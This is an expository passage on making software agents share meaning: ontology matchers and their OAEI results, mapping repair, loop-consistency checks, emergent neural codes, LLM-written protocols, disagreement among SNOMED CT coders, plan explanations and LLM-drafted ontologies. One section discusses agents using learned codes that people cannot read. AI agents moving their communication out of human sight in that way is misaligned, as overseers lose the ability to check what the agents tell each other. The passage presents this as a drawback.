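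### Finding the correspondences

Large ontologies have thousands of classes, so programs called matchers usually propose the correspondences. Names are the easiest evidence to use. A matcher can connect `weight` to `grossWeight` because they share a word, but it needs a list of synonyms or a comparison of embeddings to connect `HazardousCrate` to `DangerousGoods`.

Embeddings are good at finding related terms and worse at finding equivalent ones. *The Science Data Lake* (2026) describes a project that combines eight databases of scholarly papers and used embeddings to propose 16,150 correspondences involving 13 ontologies. A check of 300 of them gave these results:

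| Similarity score | Equivalent terms |
|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 of 50 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 51 of 100 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 13 of 100 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0 of 50 |

Every miss in the top two bands joined terms that were related but not equivalent. `FoodCrate` and `Perishable` are such a pair, since vaccines are perishable and tinned soup is not.

A matcher can also use the structure of the two ontologies. Once it has paired `Crate` with `Package`, their subclasses are more likely to match each other. Shared instances are evidence too. Suppose 40 crates have passed through both firms. The depot recorded 12 as hazardous, the partner recorded 10 as dangerous, and 9 are on both lists. An overlap of 9 out of the 13 crates on either list is strong evidence that the two terms are related. The other four show that the definitions differ somewhere, perhaps over car batteries.

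The matcher then has to choose among its candidates. If it pairs `HazardousCrate` with both `DangerousGoods` and `Aerosol`, at most one of them can mean the same thing, because the partner's ontology treats them as different classes. *Open Ontologies* (2026) tested the effect of this choice by matching the terms of a human anatomy with those of a mouse anatomy. Forcing one-to-one pairs raised the F-measure from 0.182 to 0.832. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of proposed correspondences that are right) with recall (the share of the right ones that the matcher proposed). The pairs were chosen by stable matching, which ensures that no two terms would both score higher with each other than with the partners they have. Changing the weight given to each kind of evidence moved the score by less than 0.004, although the structural evidence in this test was mostly zero,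 so there was little to reweight.

### Logical repair

A mapping can contradict the ontologies it connects. Suppose the matcher proposes that `GeneralFreight` means the same as `OrdinaryCrate`, and that `Aerosol` is narrower than `HazardousCrate`. The partner classifies aerosols as general freight. Every aerosol would then be both ordinary and hazardous, which the depot's rule 1 forbids, so `Aerosol` could never have a member. A reasoner can find such impossible classes by combining the two ontologies with the mapping.

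Repair removes correspondences until every class can have members again. A common method drops the one with the lowest score, which here is the correct statement that aerosols are hazardous. The mistake is in the other correspondence, because the partner's general freight includes goods that the depot would class as hazardous. This repair removes the contradiction, but the depot will load the partner's aerosols next to food.

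It would be better to weaken the wrong correspondence. If `OrdinaryCrate` is narrower than `GeneralFreight`, both facts about aerosols can be kept. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) takes this approach with 13 pairs of ontologies. A reasoner checks whether each proposed correspondence holds at its claimed strength, and the method downgrades those that don't. It also measures how much of each vocabulary remains unmapped, since a mapping can avoid every contradiction by connecting very little.

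### How well matchers do

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared matchers every year for two decades. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 matchers and 12 sets of tests. The table gives F-measures for the anatomy test and for a set of seven ontologies about organising conferences, which matchers connect pair by pair.

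| Matcher | Anatomy | Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.941 | 0.63 |
| Agent-OM (LLM agents) | 0.920 | 0.61 |
| ALIN | 0.912 | 0.65 |
| LogMapLLM (LogMap with an LLM) | 0.899 | not entered |
| LogMap | 0.881 | 0.64 |
| Identical names only | 0.766 | 0.53 |

The matchers that used large language models (LLMs) were thus competitive in 2025 but led neither test. Agent-OM relies on LLMs most. According to *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025), it compares terms by their names, their written descriptions and their place in the ontology's hierarchy and logic. Each comparison ranks the candidates, and Agent-OM combines the rankings instead of averaging the scores, so that a term with no description isn't penalised too heavily. An LLM then checks the best candidates.

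LogMapLLM uses a language model only for doubtful cases. LogMap, an older matcher that relies on names, structure and logical repair, finds candidate correspondences and passes those it is unsure of to a Gemini 2.5 model. Lushnei and colleagues (2026) chose this division because experts' time is expensive when ontologies are large. In *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), the model raised LogMap's precision on all six biomedical tests, by 0.05 to 0.11, and changed recall by at most 0.025. The model only judges LogMap's candidates, so it can reject wrong ones but can't find correspondences that LogMap missed.

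Another variant, LogMapBio, looks for missing matches without an LLM, using a public library of biomedical ontologies. If a term from each ontology matches the same term in a library ontology, LogMapBio proposes the two as a match. In a test on two disease vocabularies, recall rose from 0.456 to 0.609. Over the five tests in the biomedical set, LogMapBio ranked first on average and LogMapLLM second.

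The language models in these entries were already old. Agent-OM used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for the small tests and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, for the biomedical ones. It scored below plain LogMap in all four biomedical tests with a published result. Qiang and colleagues found that Llama sometimes treated "A is a subclass of B" and "B is a subclass of A" as a contradiction, although together they mean that A and B are equivalent. Current models would probably do better, but they may improve less on structure than on wording, since *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) still found LLMs good at proposing matches between similarly named terms and weak at using the ontology's structure.

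Agent-OM's mappings also needed repair. In the conference tests, 8 of its 21 mappings produced impossible classes, while LogMap's produced none.

Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a "performance plateau" among established methods. Help from people could improve their performance. In another set of tests, a program simulates a user who confirms or rejects suggestions. ALIN's score on the conference ontologies rose from 0.665 without a user to 0.790 with a user who was always right, but fell to 0.635 with one who was wrong a fifth of the time.

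Most of these tests cover only equivalent terms, which makes the matchers look better than they are. A new set in 2025 used commercial product codes, in which equivalence is rare. The answer key for two of the schemes, GPC and UNSPSC, lists 255 equivalent pairs and 17,738 that only overlap. Even with partial credit for nearly right relations, no matcher averaged above 0.13 on the five product-code tests, though none of the LLM-based matchers took part.

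Some correspondences involve more than two terms. If the partner had no class for dangerous goods but recorded a United Nations (UN) hazard number on each dangerous package, the depot would need the correspondence "`HazardousCrate` means a `Package` that has a UN number". In the OAEI's conference test of such correspondences, one matcher took part, and it got none right.

### A mapping for every pair, or one hub

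If every firm maps its ontology directly to every other firm's, *n* firms need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings. If each maps its ontology to a common hub, they need *n*. Both approaches need three mappings for three firms, but ten firms need 45 direct mappings or 10 to a hub. A hub also reduces upkeep, because a firm that changes its ontology revises one mapping instead of *n* − 1. However, a change to the hub may affect every firm.

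A hub requires all the firms to accept its definitions, including firms that would never have dealt with each other. They also lose any distinction the hub leaves out. Suppose the depot and its partner both separate flammable from corrosive goods, but the hub has only "hazardous". A direct mapping would preserve the difference, but a message through the hub loses it, and Heng proves that no later translation can restore a distinction that an earlier format has lost. The hub could include every distinction that any two firms want to exchange, but it would then grow with each new member, and Gruber's advice to claim as little as possible would become hard to follow.

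Firms that exchange a lot in one narrow area can map their vocabularies for that area directly to each other and use the hub for everything else. This preserves the detail they need there, but it creates loops of mappings, which need their own checks.

### Mappings that fail only together

Heng gives the example of three agents that share one steel beam. The design agent records its length in metres, the fabrication agent in millimetres and the cost agent in inches, with these conversions between them:

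```
Design to Fabrication     1 m × 1000 = 1000 mm
Fabrication to Cost       1000 mm ÷ 25 = 40 in      (should be ÷ 25.4)
Cost to Design            40 in × 0.0254 = 1.016 m
```

The factor of 25 is plausible, and if Fabrication converts a length to inches and Cost converts it back with the same factor, the result is the original number. The mistake appears only when the length passes through all three agents and 1 m comes back as 1.016 m. After ten circuits it would be 1.17 m.

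In general, a network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns the value it started with. You can check this without trying every loop by picking just enough links to connect every agent, carrying one value along them, and testing each remaining link against the values at its two ends. The number of tests is the number of links, minus the number of agents, plus one for each separate network, so the three beam agents need one test and ten firms with all 45 pairwise mappings need 36.

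Heng checked this on 1,800 artificial networks in which each link was labelled "same" or "opposite". In 600 of them, Heng flipped the label of one link on a loop. Tests of single agents or single links found none of the flipped links, nor did the common shortcut of replacing each agent's description with a standard identifier. Testing all loops of up to six links found 66% of them. The method above found all 600, as the theorem guarantees, with an average of about four tests per network.

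Ten firms connected only through a hub have no loops, so their translations can't disagree in this way, but they can still be wrong. If the conversion between the hub and a firm that works in inches used 25 millimetres to the inch instead of 25.4, a one-metre beam would reach that firm as 40 inches, and translating the length through the network and back would not reveal the error. Pairwise mappings are redundant, so comparing them exposes mistakes that go unnoticed with a hub. A depot with a hub should therefore test each mapping against something outside the network, such as a beam that both parties have measured.

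Loops cause a similar problem for classes. Suppose the depot adds `ChilledCrate` for anything that needs refrigeration, and a wholesaler joins the network:

```
Depot  FoodCrate           =  Partner  Perishable
Partner  Perishable        =  Wholesaler  ChilledGoods
Wholesaler  ChilledGoods   =  Depot  ChilledCrate
```

Each mapping pairs just two terms, and a hurried reviewer might approve all three. Together they make `FoodCrate` and `ChilledCrate` the same class, so a crate of vaccines is classified as food and a crate of tinned soup is sent to the refrigerator. LogMapBio finds new matches by following chains of this sort, which are a good source of suggestions but unreliable as proof that two terms match.

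Heng looked for such collisions in the mappings that matchers had submitted for the OAEI's seven conference ontologies. The test flagged any chain of "same as" links that joined two distinct terms of one ontology and could not be found by checking any single pair of ontologies. At least one such chain appeared in 23 of the 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, with some in every year, and in five of the seven networks from 2025. Five matchers, for instance, merged `Author` with `Author_of_paper` in one ontology.

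A collision is a warning rather than a logical contradiction, because an ontology may have two names for one thing. Collisions do point towards mistakes, though. In the 2025 networks, 41.7% of the correspondences on flagged chains were missing from the official answer key, compared with 27.0% of the others. The key is incomplete, so some of the missing correspondences may be right. More than half of the correspondences on flagged chains were in the key, so a reviewer checking each one against it would have approved these.

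Splitting the work among several agents can cause the same collisions. Heng built 40 tasks from real OAEI candidates and gave them to a language model. Each task contained a conflict that could not be detected from any single pair.

| Who decides which correspondences to keep | Tasks with a hidden collision | Average F-measure |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees every ontology | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
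| One agent for each pair of ontologies | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent for each pair, plus a check of each pair | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| One agent for each pair, plus a check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The single agent resolved every conflict without help, applying the rules that "same as" is transitive and that two terms of one ontology should stay distinct. When each pair went to a separate agent, the model was just as capable, but no agent had the evidence it needed. The network check found all nine collisions and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without conflicts.

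The loss of accuracy came from the repair. The program sent each flagged chain to every agent responsible for part of it, and each agent dropped its own link. The agents removed 47 correspondences to fix nine conflicts, when one well-chosen removal per conflict would have been enough. Having a single agent look at the whole chain and choose which link to cut would probably avoid most of this loss. If one agent can consider all the candidates at once, giving it the whole job is even simpler.

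### Correcting a mapping through use

All these methods settle the mapping before the agents talk. Jérôme Euzenat, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, has studied agents that start with a bad mapping and correct it as they interact. In his simulations, each agent has its own ontology, random mappings connect the ontologies, and no agent sees the whole network. When two agents encounter an object, one uses the mapping to work out which of the other's classes the object belongs to, and the other compares this answer with its own classification. If the classifications are incompatible, the agents delete the correspondence they used or replace it with a weaker one.

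In Euzenat's 2017 experiments, the agents eventually stopped making mistakes, and the surviving correspondences had a precision of 100%. Recall was harder to achieve, because agents that only delete correspondences lose correct ones that they could have recovered. The 2017 version came closer to the correct mapping partly because it let agents propose a new correspondence whenever they discarded one.

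This method could fix the error that logical repair left at the depot. The first time the partner sent an aerosol as general freight and an inspector classed it as hazardous, the agents would learn that `GeneralFreight` is broader than `OrdinaryCrate`. But the agents discover each mistake only after one of them has made it, so the firms would do better to play the game on records of past deliveries than on crates about to be loaded with food. Both sides must also be able to classify the same object independently.

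Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels, went further in the 1990s with agents that had no vocabulary at all. In the simplest version of his language games, two agents look at the same object:

1. The speaker says a word for the object, and invents one if it has none.
2. If the hearer already has that word for the object, both forget any other words they had for it.
3. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list.

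Agents that repeat this in random pairs end up with one word for each object, although nobody chose it. In 2006 Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues found that the number of games needed grows as the population to the power of 1.5. Ten times as many agents therefore need about 32 times as many games in total, or roughly three times as many per agent. At the depot the first step would be difficult, because two robots can't look at a rule, such as one that a crate may not travel with food, in the way they can both look at the crate.

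### Codes that agents learn in training

Neural networks can also develop signals while they train on a task. In a game that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues studied in 2017, a sender sees two pictures, is told which one is the target, and sends one symbol to a receiver. The receiver sees the same pictures and uses the symbol to pick the target. Both earn a reward if the receiver picks correctly, and only this reward gives the symbols a meaning.

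Such codes can work well and still make little sense to anyone else. Satwik Kottur and colleagues, also in 2017, trained two agents to talk about 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and style. One agent could see the object, and the other had to report two of its attributes. The agents achieved nearly perfect scores. When they had plenty of symbols, the agent that saw the object used a different symbol for each object and had no symbols for attributes such as "red" or "square". An observer who had worked out the symbols for some of the objects would therefore have had no help in interpreting the rest.

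In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed that agents trained on a picture game like Lazaridou's could also play it with images of random noise, so their symbols evidently did not depend on recognising what was in the pictures. Labelling the symbols with English words such as "dog" or "car" would therefore have been misleading, even if the labels fitted the training pictures well.

### Protocols that LLM agents write themselves

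Agents that understand ordinary language can discuss what their terms should mean. Agora, a protocol that Samuele Marro and colleagues at Oxford published in 2024, relies on this ability. Two LLM agents begin in natural language. If they expect to exchange the same kind of message often, they write a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format and its meaning. Each later message carries a short code computed from the document's text, so the receiver can tell which version applies. The agents can have a model write ordinary programs to produce and read these messages, and they return to natural language when something unusual comes up.

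Marro and colleagues compared Agora with plain natural language in a simulated network of 100 LLM agents. Agora cost about a fifth as much, mainly because programs handled routine messages without calling a language model.

A protocol document is in effect a small ontology that two agents wrote for one purpose. It can specify details that the MCP and A2A standards leave to free text. For example, the depot and its American partner could use one to agree that weights are in kilograms. But protocol documents have the same problems as other pairwise mappings. Ten firms could end up with 45 documents, one for each pair, and nothing in the procedure checks that a term keeps its meaning when it is translated through several firms and back to the first.

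### The case against agreeing in advance

*Liquid Interfaces* (Correa de Sá, Lopes Filho and Schmiedel, 2026) argues against fixing a vocabulary before agents meet. It contrasts "liquid" agents, which interpret and adapt, with "solid" interfaces, which accept only the form their designers foresaw. In its example, a storm closes a port and a logistics agent asks the routing system for an alternative. The system can return only "Route Unavailable", so a person has to telephone suppliers and update several programs by hand. The paper argues that in open settings, where new services appear and capabilities change, agreeing on a global ontology beforehand takes too much effort and the ontology goes out of date.

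The protocol makes agreement temporary. An agent announces an intention, such as delivering a container within 200 km of the closed port. Other agents make offers, and the parties negotiate and accept terms before anyone acts. When the job is finished, a final message cancels the negotiated terms and permissions. Agents are not allowed to treat them as binding in later jobs, so they have no old interface to maintain.

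Correa de Sá and colleagues want negotiation to complement fixed contracts. The agents have to reduce their uncertainty about each other's meaning by a chosen fraction within a set number of rounds. If they fail, they either simplify the goal or fall back on a small core ontology agreed in advance. By including this fallback, the researchers accept that critical actions need a shared vocabulary, and the remaining disagreement is over how large it should be.

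Uncertainty is also a doubtful test of understanding. The formula uses estimated probabilities that a message serves the intention. A language model may confidently read 200 as pounds when the depot meant kilograms, so the agents would pass the test but overload the van. Discarding the terms after every job removes another safeguard, because agents can't correct a faulty correspondence they haven't kept. Agora's savings, by contrast, came from reusing what the agents had agreed. Correa de Sá and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear whether negotiating afresh each time would cost less than maintaining an ontology.

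Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, criticise the use of natural language between agents, while crediting KQML and FIPA's language with precise meanings. A language model represents a situation internally as long lists of numbers. Different internal states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can't recover the sender's state exactly. They argue that the resulting errors build up over a conversation until the agents' behaviour diverges. They ask whether developers should design models from the start for structured communication with one another.

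If the argument is right, it also counts against an ontology, which has far fewer expressions than English. `hazardous(C2)` discards nearly everything a model computed from a photograph of crate C2. But the loader only needs to know which van C2 may go in, so the lost detail matters only if it would change what the loader does. Errors also need not accumulate when agents reread a shared store instead of relying on a long conversation.

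If agents exchanged internal states directly, they would face the mapping problem again. Two models trained separately use different numbers for the same thing, so the partner's model cannot use a vector from the depot's model until somebody builds a translation between them. Models with identical parameters avoid this, but then every agent has to come from the same developer, and the agents will tend to make the same mistakes.

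The strongest objection to learned codes is that people and programs outside the conversation can't check what the agents tell each other. Zhou and colleagues accept that natural language makes agents easier for people to supervise, and that codes learned in training serve the task and not human readers. Kottur's agents show how unreadable a code can be to people while still serving the task. A robot fleet that runs a single model could still use a learned code for split-second coordination, where no person would read the messages anyway. But the depot should require any claim that changes the shared state to be made in the ontology's terms. A dispatcher can question `hazardous(C2)` and a program can test it against rule 2, but neither can check a list of numbers.

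## How people apply and maintain the shared vocabulary

A dispatcher and an inspector can sensibly discuss whether `hazardous(C2)` is true only if they mean the same thing by "hazardous". People choose such terms by looking at a crate or a patient, and no schema can check that a colleague would have chosen the same one. The best evidence on how often people agree comes from medicine, because hospitals have long used shared codes to describe illnesses.

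SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary for clinical records, with about 368,000 active concepts, including diseases, findings, procedures and substances. It is a full ontology, with subclasses and logical definitions for some concepts. Someone coding a record can pick a ready-made concept such as "Severe asthma" or combine "Asthma" with "Severe".

### How often trained coders agree

For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer sent 319 question-and-answer pairs from 15 studies of rare diseases to three professional medical coding companies. Each company chose the SNOMED CT concepts that captured the core of each question. The researchers found no significant agreement among the three, even under what they called a "very liberal" definition of agreement.

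Two different codings can mean the same thing. For example, "Asthma" plus "Severe" is equivalent to "Severe asthma". In *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) ran the companies' codes through software that puts each coding in a standard form and tests whether two codings are equivalent or one is broader than the other. For each pair of companies, about half the codings were related, mostly because one was broader. The pair that matched best had equivalent codings for only 33% of the questions.

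Chiang and colleagues (2006) had three physicians assign codes using two search tools. All three agreed 44% of the time with one tool and 53% with the other, so part of the disagreement came from the search software.

The European project ASSESS CT tested whether SNOMED CT could serve as a common terminology for the European Union. *Quantitative analysis of manual annotation of clinical text samples* (Miñarro-Giménez, Cornet and colleagues, 2019) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8. The English-language coders scored 0.64 on their choice of codes, and 0.37 when they also had to agree on how well the codes fitted the text. The Swedish and Dutch coders scored 0.55 and 0.30, and the French 0.40 and 0.22. The English coders scored almost the same with a collection of other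 medical terminologies, so the problem was not unique to SNOMED CT.

### Why they disagree

Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2018), in *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT*, compared the two English coders' work on 231 phrases with a reference version that two experts had prepared. The coders agreed with each other on 67 phrases (29%), and 50 of these matched the reference. The researchers then sorted the departures from the reference by cause, allowing more than one cause per phrase.

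| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 156 | A coder read "MVT", an abbreviation for three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin |
| Gaps in the coding rules | 38 | No rule said whether "blood pressure" is a finding or a thing to measure |
| Structure of SNOMED CT | 22 | "Former smoker" became "Ex-smoker" or "Smoker" plus "In the past" |
| Similar names | 22 | "Worried" has the synonym "Anxious cognitions", but "Anxiety" is a separate concept |
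| Ambiguous language | 9 | The word "muscle" was missing from a note on the strength of a tongue |

Most of the cases were human errors, but this category includes reasonable codings that expressed the right meaning. Some coders only broke the rule that they should use as few codes as possible, for example by coding a urine drug screening as a drug test plus a urine specimen when one concept covers both. The researchers inferred the causes without asking the coders.

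A reasoner could not resolve any of the disagreements in this study, although logic should be able to reconcile two correct codings of "former smoker". SNOMED CT has no formal definition that connects "Ex-smoker" with "Smoker" and "In the past", so a program treats them as different. Many concepts also lack a definition for human readers. *On the Annotation of Health Care Pathways* counts 2,539 terms related to diabetes and notes that SNOMED CT's terms come without explicit diagnostic criteria.

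People may also want different things from the same label. Suppose a crate of cordless drills with lithium batteries arrives at the depot:

```
Crate C6: cordless drills with lithium batteries

Loader      Could it spoil food beside it?    No     OrdinaryCrate(C6)
Inspector   Could it catch fire?              Yes    HazardousCrate(C6)
```

The inspector and the loader have both looked inside the crate, and both are right about it. The rules for merging conflicting reports would not help, because no further evidence about C6 can settle what the label "hazardous" is for. If the inspector's label stands, rule 2 keeps the drills away from food for no good reason, but if the loader's stands, nobody plans for a fire.

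The depot could record `fire_risk` and `can_spoil_food` separately and rewrite rule 2 to use only the latter. Each question would then have one answer. But every distinction gives people another term to choose from, and without written guidance on when to use each term, they may choose differently, as happens with SNOMED CT.

### Has agreement improved?

Recent studies report higher figures. In *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025) had two rheumatologists code lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters. Their codes matched exactly for 73% of the lines overall, including 82% of those with one diagnosis but only 8% of those with several.

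This task was easier than the earlier ones because both doctors worked in the same specialty and followed a guideline written for the study. The comparison also covered only diagnoses and similar findings, so disagreements over a word like "severe" did not count. The higher figures suggest that people agree more when the task is narrow and the rules are shared. They don't show that coders have become more consistent, because no study here repeats an earlier one under the same conditions.

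The study also shows that whether a code is acceptable depends on what it is used for. A panel of clinicians rejected the code "Disorder of colon" for "mild colitis", although it is only one step above the right concept in the hierarchy. But Del-Pinto and colleagues point out that a researcher looking for anyone with arthritis can use a code that would be useless to a department looking for one subtype.

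*Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help coders. Three professional coders at a hospital in Seoul coded 2,261 phrases, mostly one to three words long. About four months later they coded the same phrases again, this time with a list of concepts suggested by a system built on GPT-4 Turbo. Overlap between two coders is the number of concepts both chose, divided by the number either chose.

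| | Unaided | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, all phrases | 0.915 | 0.639 |
| Overlap, phrases with one concept | 0.969 | 0.836 |
| Overlap, phrases with several concepts | 0.862 | 0.450 |
| First choice correct | 0.837 | 0.868 |
| Minutes per phrase | 1.57 | 0.72 |

With the list, the coders became faster and slightly more accurate, but they agreed with each other less. Lee and colleagues explain that the list showed the coders more valid concepts, so they could make different correct choices. One coder also recorded about 3,700 concepts in the aided round while the others recorded about 2,600 each, which by itself would lower the overlap. The time saving is less certain because the coders reported their own unaided times.

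A tool that helps each person can therefore make a team's records harder to search. But a team can also agree on wrong answers. When the coders worked unaided on phrases with one concept, they chose almost identically, but their first choice matched the reference only 83% of the time. They had shared training and guidance, and apparently made some of the same mistakes.

### Language models as coders

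Language models can choose codes without a person, but they sometimes produce codes that don't exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, all since superseded, on hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes were missing from the current American edition of SNOMED CT. Some were retired codes, and others came from another country's edition.

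When a search program gave the models five candidate codes for each phrase, they produced almost no invalid codes, but the valid codes were still often wrong. The best model scored 15% on the benchmark's measure of overlap with the reference, compared with 50% for a dictionary-based program trained on similar documents. This accuracy comparison is weak because Born and colleagues sell a competing product and used it to help label the test documents. Anyone can check the count of invalid codes, though, by looking the codes up.

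Choosing a code from a shorter list is easier. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 28 of 33 models had an F-measure above 0.8 when they picked from search results in a primary care scheme much smaller than SNOMED CT. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* reports a best score of 83% for finding the medical phrases in a record but only 39% for linking them to the right SNOMED CT concepts.

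Models seem to do worst on the terms that people also apply inconsistently. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared seven models with people who coded descriptions of rituals. The models agreed with each other less than the people did, and scored 0.57 on a feature that people coded almost identically but 0.31 on features where people often disagreed. When categories are well specified, a model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people sorting research papers into 22 categories agreed on 66%, and a model agreed with one of them on 67% and the other on 82%. If the depot's definition of "hazardous" is vague, both its staff and its software would probably apply the term inconsistently.

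### Explaining a plan in terms a person holds

Even people who use the terms identically can be surprised by a plan, because the planner may have information they lack. Suppose the dispatcher wants as much spare capacity in van A as possible and believes that C2 holds ordinary goods. The dispatcher expects C1 and C2 in van A, with 50 kg to spare, but the planner puts C1 and C3 there and fills the van. The explanation "this is the best loading" would be true in the planner's model but would not help the dispatcher.

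*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls such an answer a soliloquy and proposes that an explanation should change the person's model until the system's plan is the best one in that model too. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) formalises this. If *M* is the system's model and *H* is its estimate of the person's, an explanation is a set of changes *E* to *H* that makes a plan optimal in *M* optimal in *H* as well. The system searches the differences between *M* and *H* for such a set, usually the smallest.

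Suppose that the planner's model differs from the dispatcher's in three ways:

| What the planner knows | Dispatcher's best loading for van A after learning only this |
|---|---|
| Van A leaves half an hour later | C1 and C2 (unchanged) |
| C2 is hazardous | C1 and C3 |
| C3 is too tall for van B | C1 and C3 |

The departure time explains nothing. Either of the other two facts is a complete explanation, and the two are equally small. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be more than one smallest explanation and that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently. The choice matters because a dispatcher who hears only about C3's height accepts today's plan but still believes that C2 is harmless, and could put chemicals next to food tomorrow. For safety, a system should mention the hazard even when a shorter explanation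 would do.

The method depends on *H*, but nobody can directly observe what the dispatcher believes. The depot's store could estimate those beliefs roughly by logging which versions of which records the dispatcher has seen, though the log would miss anything the dispatcher learned by telephone. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) avoids the estimate by letting the person question the plan. If the dispatcher asks why C2 isn't in van A, the planner adds the constraint that C2 must go in van A, plans again and finds no loading that obeys both the weight limits and the hazard rule. This shows the dispatcher that the alternative is impossible.

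Sometimes the person is right and the planner's model needs correcting. The dispatcher may know, for example, that the customer swapped the contents of C2 this morning. A depot should let people respond to an explanation with a report, which is stored with its source like any other observation.

*Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that to explain themselves and take advice, AI systems need terms people understand, whether or not they reason with those terms internally. This requires only a common interface, as does Gruber's ontological commitment. But the paper does not test its argument experimentally, and the coding studies show that people can use the same word and mean different things by it. A dispatcher who thinks "hazardous" means "has an orange sticker" may accept "C2 is hazardous" and still misjudge the next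 crate. An explanation that adds the definition and the evidence, such as "its contents are on the official list, and the inspector opened it at 09:12", would expose the difference.

### Changing a definition

Someone will eventually want to correct a shared definition. Suppose a depot classed crates as hazardous by their stickers until March, when it switched to the official list of hazardous goods. In February, a clerk had recorded crate C7, which was full of batteries but had no sticker, as ordinary. That record was correct under the old definition but is wrong under the new one, although the crate's contents have not changed.

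If the depot rewrites the definition, the store will mix two meanings under one name, and no reasoner will detect this. It is safer to give the new meaning a new name or version, keep the old term readable, and stop people from using the old term for new records. SNOMED CT similarly marks retired concepts as inactive instead of deleting them. If the clerk recorded C7's contents, a program can check them against the official list to convert the record. If the clerk recorded only the label, somebody has to open the crate, or the record has to become "unknown". This is a good reason to store each classification with the evidence for it.

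Other agents depend on the old meaning too. The partner firm's mapping may no longer be correct, and the photograph classifier will keep detecting stickers until somebody relabels its training pictures.

SNOMED CT routinely faces these problems, and its International Edition now changes every month. Born and colleagues had to update the labels in an existing set of hospital records to the March 2025 US edition before they could use it. SNOMED International, which maintains the terminology, describes converting records from other schemes or free text to SNOMED CT so that analysts can query everything together.

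A country's edition combines the international release with that country's extension. The depot could divide authority in the same way. A loader who needs a class for refrigerated crates could add it under an existing class, since nobody else has to use it. Changing `HazardousCrate` affects everyone, so someone responsible for the hazard rule should approve the change after the people who run the planner, the classifier and the partner's mapping have checked what it would break. With local extensions, a code can be valid in one country and missing in another, as the language models' mistakes showed, so each record should name its edition.

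That person should also rule on disputed crates. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people classified how language models behave when a user pushes them, and their agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.79 after rulings on their disagreements. The paper cautions that the higher figure mostly measures how consistent one person's rulings were. That consistency may be enough for a depot that wants uniform labels, provided the rulings are in writing. The best way to test the written rulings is to have a new employee who has read nothing else label a dozen old crates. If the new employee's labels differ from the inspector's, the rulings need more detail.

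### Ontologies drafted by language models

Writing definitions takes time, so developers have tried giving the job to language models. Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne (2026), in *Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text*, had a model turn two synthetic life insurance contracts into OWL ontologies. A model first wrote questions that each ontology should be able to answer, such as how much a beneficiary receives when the policyholder dies. It wrote 161 for one contract and 149 for the other.

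One version of the system used a single agent that wrote the ontology page by page. The other divided the work among four roles. A domain expert listed the concepts and rules on the page, a manager planned how to model them, a coder wrote the OWL, and a quality assurer checked it. A parser and a reasoner tested the result for syntax and logic errors. A model then wrote each test question in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF data, and another model graded the answer, with partial credit.

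| | One agent | Four roles |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries, contract 1 | 63% | 62% |
| Test queries, contract 2 | 40% | 44% |
| Looser test, contract 1 | 60% | 71% |
| Looser test, contract 2 | 45% | 55% |
| Quality of structure (1 to 5), contract 1 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Quality of structure (1 to 5), contract 2 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

In the looser test, a model read the relevant part of the ontology and answered in English. Five other language models judged the structure.

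Dividing the work improved the ontology's structure much more than it improved the answers to formal queries. Talukder and colleagues credit the manager's plan for the improvement, because the final checks often went badly. The agent that repaired errors sometimes added commas and semicolons at random until the researchers stopped it.

The query scores are low considering that the system had the questions while it built the ontologies. Some marks were lost to grading errors, because the grader could reject a correct answer when the query returned a policy's identifier and the answer key had "the Policy". The researchers also ran each version only once and used a model of about 30 billion parameters, a size a firm might run on its own machines. Today's strongest models would probably do better.

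The model often created a new class when an existing one would have served, a problem people also have with SNOMED CT. With four roles, the score for avoiding such duplicates rose from 1.0 to 2.4 on the first contract but fell from 2.0 to 1.8 on the second. Duplicate classes give later users several ways to record one fact, as with "Ex-smoker" and "Smoker" plus "In the past". A reasoner doesn't report duplicates as errors, nor does it report a payment of 5,000 with no currency, another modelling mistake the paper describes.

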